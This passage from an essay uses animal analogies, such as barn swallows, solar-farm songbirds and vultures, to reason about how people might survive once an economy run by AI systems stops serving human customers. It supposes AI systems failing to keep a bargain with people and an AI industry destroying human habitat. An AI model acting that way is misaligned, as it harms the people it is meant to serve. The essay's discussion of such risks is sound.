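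Rats, pigeons and cockroaches are poor models for this second world, because they all depend on a host that eats. The barn swallow is a better one, since it nests on buildings but catches its own insects, much as people might shelter in disused AI buildings and farm nearby. The songbirds at the New Mexico solar farm also lived on insects, which the operators had left room for. Both cases depend on nearby land that supports plants and insects, and an industry without customers would have no reason of its own to keep such land.

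The animals' failures are a much better guide to what could happen to people than their successes, because a host can poison its surroundings or build over a habitat whether or not it eats. People might notice the danger sooner than the vultures could, but that wouldn't stop the industry causing it.

The animal cases don't help predict whether AI systems would keep a bargain, how fast their industry would expand, or what would happen if only some of them served people. They also can't show how the first world might turn into the second. That could happen gradually, as fewer people had money to spend and more of the economy's output went to machines. Shops might stay full for paying customers until shortly before supplying them stopped being worthwhile. Farmland, seed and the skills to use them would be much easier to keep while the shops were still open than to recover afterwards.
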